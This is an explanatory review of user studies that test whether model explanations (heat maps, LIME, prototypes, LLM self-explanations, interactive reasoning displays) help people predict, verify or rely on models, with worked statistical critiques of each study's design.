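In a simulation test, people predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. Suppose they predict 60 of 100 outputs correctly without explanations and 68 of 100 with them (invented figures). The gain is 8 percentage points, or a ratio of 68/60 = 1.13. If two separate groups made the predictions, the standard error of the gain is

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100) = 0.068

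The 95% range for the 8-point difference is therefore about −5 to 21 points, so the explanations may have had no effect. With 1,000 predictions in each group, the same percentages would give a range of about 4 to 12. Real ranges are usually wider because each person makes many predictions, and some people may be unusually good or bad at the task.

Even a large gain can be misleading if the explanations reveal the model's output. Researchers therefore have to hide the explanations during the test, or explain some inputs and test people on others.

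Hase and Bansal did the latter in their forward test. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output for altered inputs twice, first without and then with explanations of its predictions on the original inputs. The alteration changed the model's output half the time, so always repeating the original output would score only 50%.

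Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that practice could account for some of the improvement in this design, because the same people always made predictions first without explanations and then with them. Their study put different people in each condition. It left out the correct labels, because these could bias people who are trying to learn what the model does. It also let participants look back at the training examples, since some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found them hard to remember.

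As a further control, one group saw heat maps that marked the visually striking parts of each image and had no connection with the model. If these maps had helped as much as real explanations, the benefit would have come from people paying closer attention to the images.

### Do ratings reveal which explanations help?

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on film-review excerpts and census records. Without explanations, participants predicted about 63% of the model's outputs for the reviews and 71% for the records. Only two gains were clear:

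- LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 points, give or take 8.8.
- A method that shows a similar training example, called a prototype, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6.

Even these results need some caution because the researchers made 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one apparent success.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7. When a rating rose from 4 to 5, the estimated change in the accuracy of their predictions was between −2.9 and 5.2 points for the reviews and between −2.6 and 5.3 for the records. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that ratings and accuracy may be weakly related, but a developer could not use the ratings to choose an explanation method. Prototypes had the lowest average rating on the census records, although they were the only method with a clear gain in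 the counterfactual tests.

One film review helps show when an explanation is useful. The model had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny". LIME and the prototype method had both identified "funny" as important. Before seeing one of these explanations, three of six participants correctly predicted that the label would stay the same. Afterwards, five of six did.

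The other review began "A bittersweet film", and the altered version changed "bittersweet" to "teary". The Anchor method, which looks for words that are enough to secure a prediction, gave only "bittersweet", so participants learned nothing from it about a review without that word. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 responses were correct. Human rationales can have the same limitation, since annotators often mark enough evidence to justify a label without indicating what would change it.

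### When do heat maps help?

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and compared six kinds of heat map on three tasks:

- In the first, a network told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass, and people had to discover this.
- In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart.
- In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its predictions in the test were wrong.

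Participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without heat maps, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
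| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Hiding patches of the image | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped a lot with the huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had trained with it correctly predicted 84.1% of the outputs, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without heat maps. But it did not clearly help with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude that an uninformative map is worse than none, although on the leaves, the group with unrelated maps did slightly better than the group without maps.

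Automatic scores did not predict these results. The researchers measured faithfulness by deleting each map's highest-ranked pixels. This measure did not explain why the maps failed on the foxes, and on the other two tasks, the least useful methods had some of the best scores. Simpler maps, which compress into smaller files, were more useful on the huskies and wolves, but there was no clear pattern for the leaves.

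The best predictor was how alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A map can show that a network uses a fox's ears, but not whether it responds to their width or their pointed tips. When both species have similar ears, knowing that the network uses them doesn't help much. This account is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and it is based on six methods and three tasks.

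If it is right, it limits how much boxes and outlines can help readers. These annotations also record where the evidence is, so training on them can move a heat map onto the fox's ears without revealing what the network detects there. Colin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a map's agreement with human annotations did not correlate with how much it helped people make decisions. Many annotation methods aim to raise this agreement, which can improve with little change in the model's behaviour.

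### More confident, but hardly more accurate

We might expect written explanations to do better, since they can state what matters as well as where it is. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested this with 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each question varied one that GPT-4 had already answered. Participants first saw only that earlier answer, and later GPT-4's explanation too.

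With the explanations, readers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each phase. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Readers who become much surer without becoming more accurate may be worse off, because they have less reason to check.

The results also varied with the type of question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the new question included extra background facts, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 wrote the question. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

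Language models that took the same test benefited far more from the explanations. The average gain was about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one, although these averages covered explanations from three models and the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. On the questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models that stand in for people can also bypass the explanations, so a high score may not mean that the explanations were useful. Methods that train explanations on simulated readers therefore need a final test with people.

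### Finding mistakes in a model's reasoning

People often need to know whether a model's answer is right more than they need to predict its next one. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to decide whether solutions to grade-school maths problems were correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. One format was plain text, and the other three had colour-coded quantities, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps.

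| Format | Correct judgments | Wrong step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Zhou and colleagues explain that they wanted to cover nine types of error without tiring the students, and that a balanced test would have needed 18 problems. But with only one correct solution per student, the study provides little evidence about whether the new formats also led people to reject correct ones.

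The second column is better evidence, because students could not find the wrong step just by suspecting every solution. The graph beat plain text by 19 points. Differences in time between individual formats were not statistically significant. As with the falling response times in Lage and colleagues' study, faster answers are also weak evidence of understanding unless they are accurate. The paper also reports the same test statistic (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for correct judgments, wrong steps and time. Three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to produce the same value, so some of these figures are probably misprints.

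All four formats contained the same reasoning, so the gains came from the display. Because the researchers used solutions with known errors, none of the students had to work out how the model reached its answer. A study of annotation should keep the display the same in every condition, as Strout and colleagues did by showing three sentences from each model. Otherwise, a better layout could account for the whole improvement.

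### Deciding whether to rely on a model

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which Sun includes in a doctoral thesis, studied people's reliance on a language model in a fact-checking task. The model judged whether claims were true or false and gave its level of certainty. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims, with up to five minutes per claim, and could open two documents the model had used as evidence. They then chose whether to use the model's prediction or do more research.

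One group saw explanations of the verdict. A second group saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the claim and the evidence agreed or conflicted. The third saw only the verdict and the level of certainty. The model was right on half the claims.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
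| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Average helpfulness rating (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Overall, participants used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on either. Warren and colleagues do not report decision accuracy separately, but the table allows a rough calculation. If the right choice is to use correct predictions and do more research on wrong ones, participants chose well 68.7% of the time without explanations, 68.3% with verdict explanations and 69.6% with uncertainty explanations. (This is a little harsh, since doing more research on a correct prediction is cautious and not exactly a mistake.)

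People nevertheless rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the verdict alone. They may have been right, because with explanations they made decisions of about the same quality while opening fewer documents. But they may also have given up a useful check by looking at less of the evidence. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, though both relationships were weak.

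The evidence is probably why the groups were so similar. Participants used it in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In pilot sessions, the researchers had asked people whether each claim was true, but they changed the question because people often read the documents and ignored the model. Simulation tests have a similar problem when participants can solve the task themselves.

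### The comparison that is still missing

Of these studies, only Strout and colleagues' compared a model trained on human annotations with one trained without them. The others tested explanations in general. A limited search found no newer study that measured whether training on human annotations helps people predict a model. The work on editable decision trees by Chen, Bai and colleagues is similar, but their participants predicted models they had rewritten themselves.

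A proper test would need four groups of people: two for the ordinary model and two for the model trained on annotations, with only one group in each pair seeing explanations. This table gives invented numbers of correct predictions, out of 100, for two possible outcomes.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60 | 68 |
| Annotations, if the model changes | 72 | 76 |
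| Annotations, if only the heat map changes | 60 | 61 |

In the first outcome, people predict the annotated model better, but mostly because its behavior is easier to guess. If the network now uses the animal instead of the snow, a person can look at the animal and guess the output without a heat map. The explanations add only 4 points, compared with 8 for the ordinary model. A study that compared only the groups with explanations would find 76 against 68 and wrongly credit the heat maps with the whole gain.

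In the second outcome, the network still uses the snow, but its heat map now highlights the animal. People would probably say the new map looks better, but they lose the clue that had helped them predict the ordinary model's answers. This is a realistic worry because maps in the husky and wolf experiment were most useful when they showed that the model had a bad reason for its answer.

Choosing test images so that the model is right on half of them is sensible for testing an explanation, but it would hide one benefit of annotation, which is that a model that makes fewer strange mistakes is easier to anticipate. Testing people on a second, ordinary sample of images would reveal this benefit.

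Such a study can be inexpensive if online workers can do the task. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 and put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, so four groups of the same size would cost around $200. A study with thirty people per group could detect an effect as large as Grad-CAM's on the huskies and wolves, but detecting a difference of a few points would require many more people.
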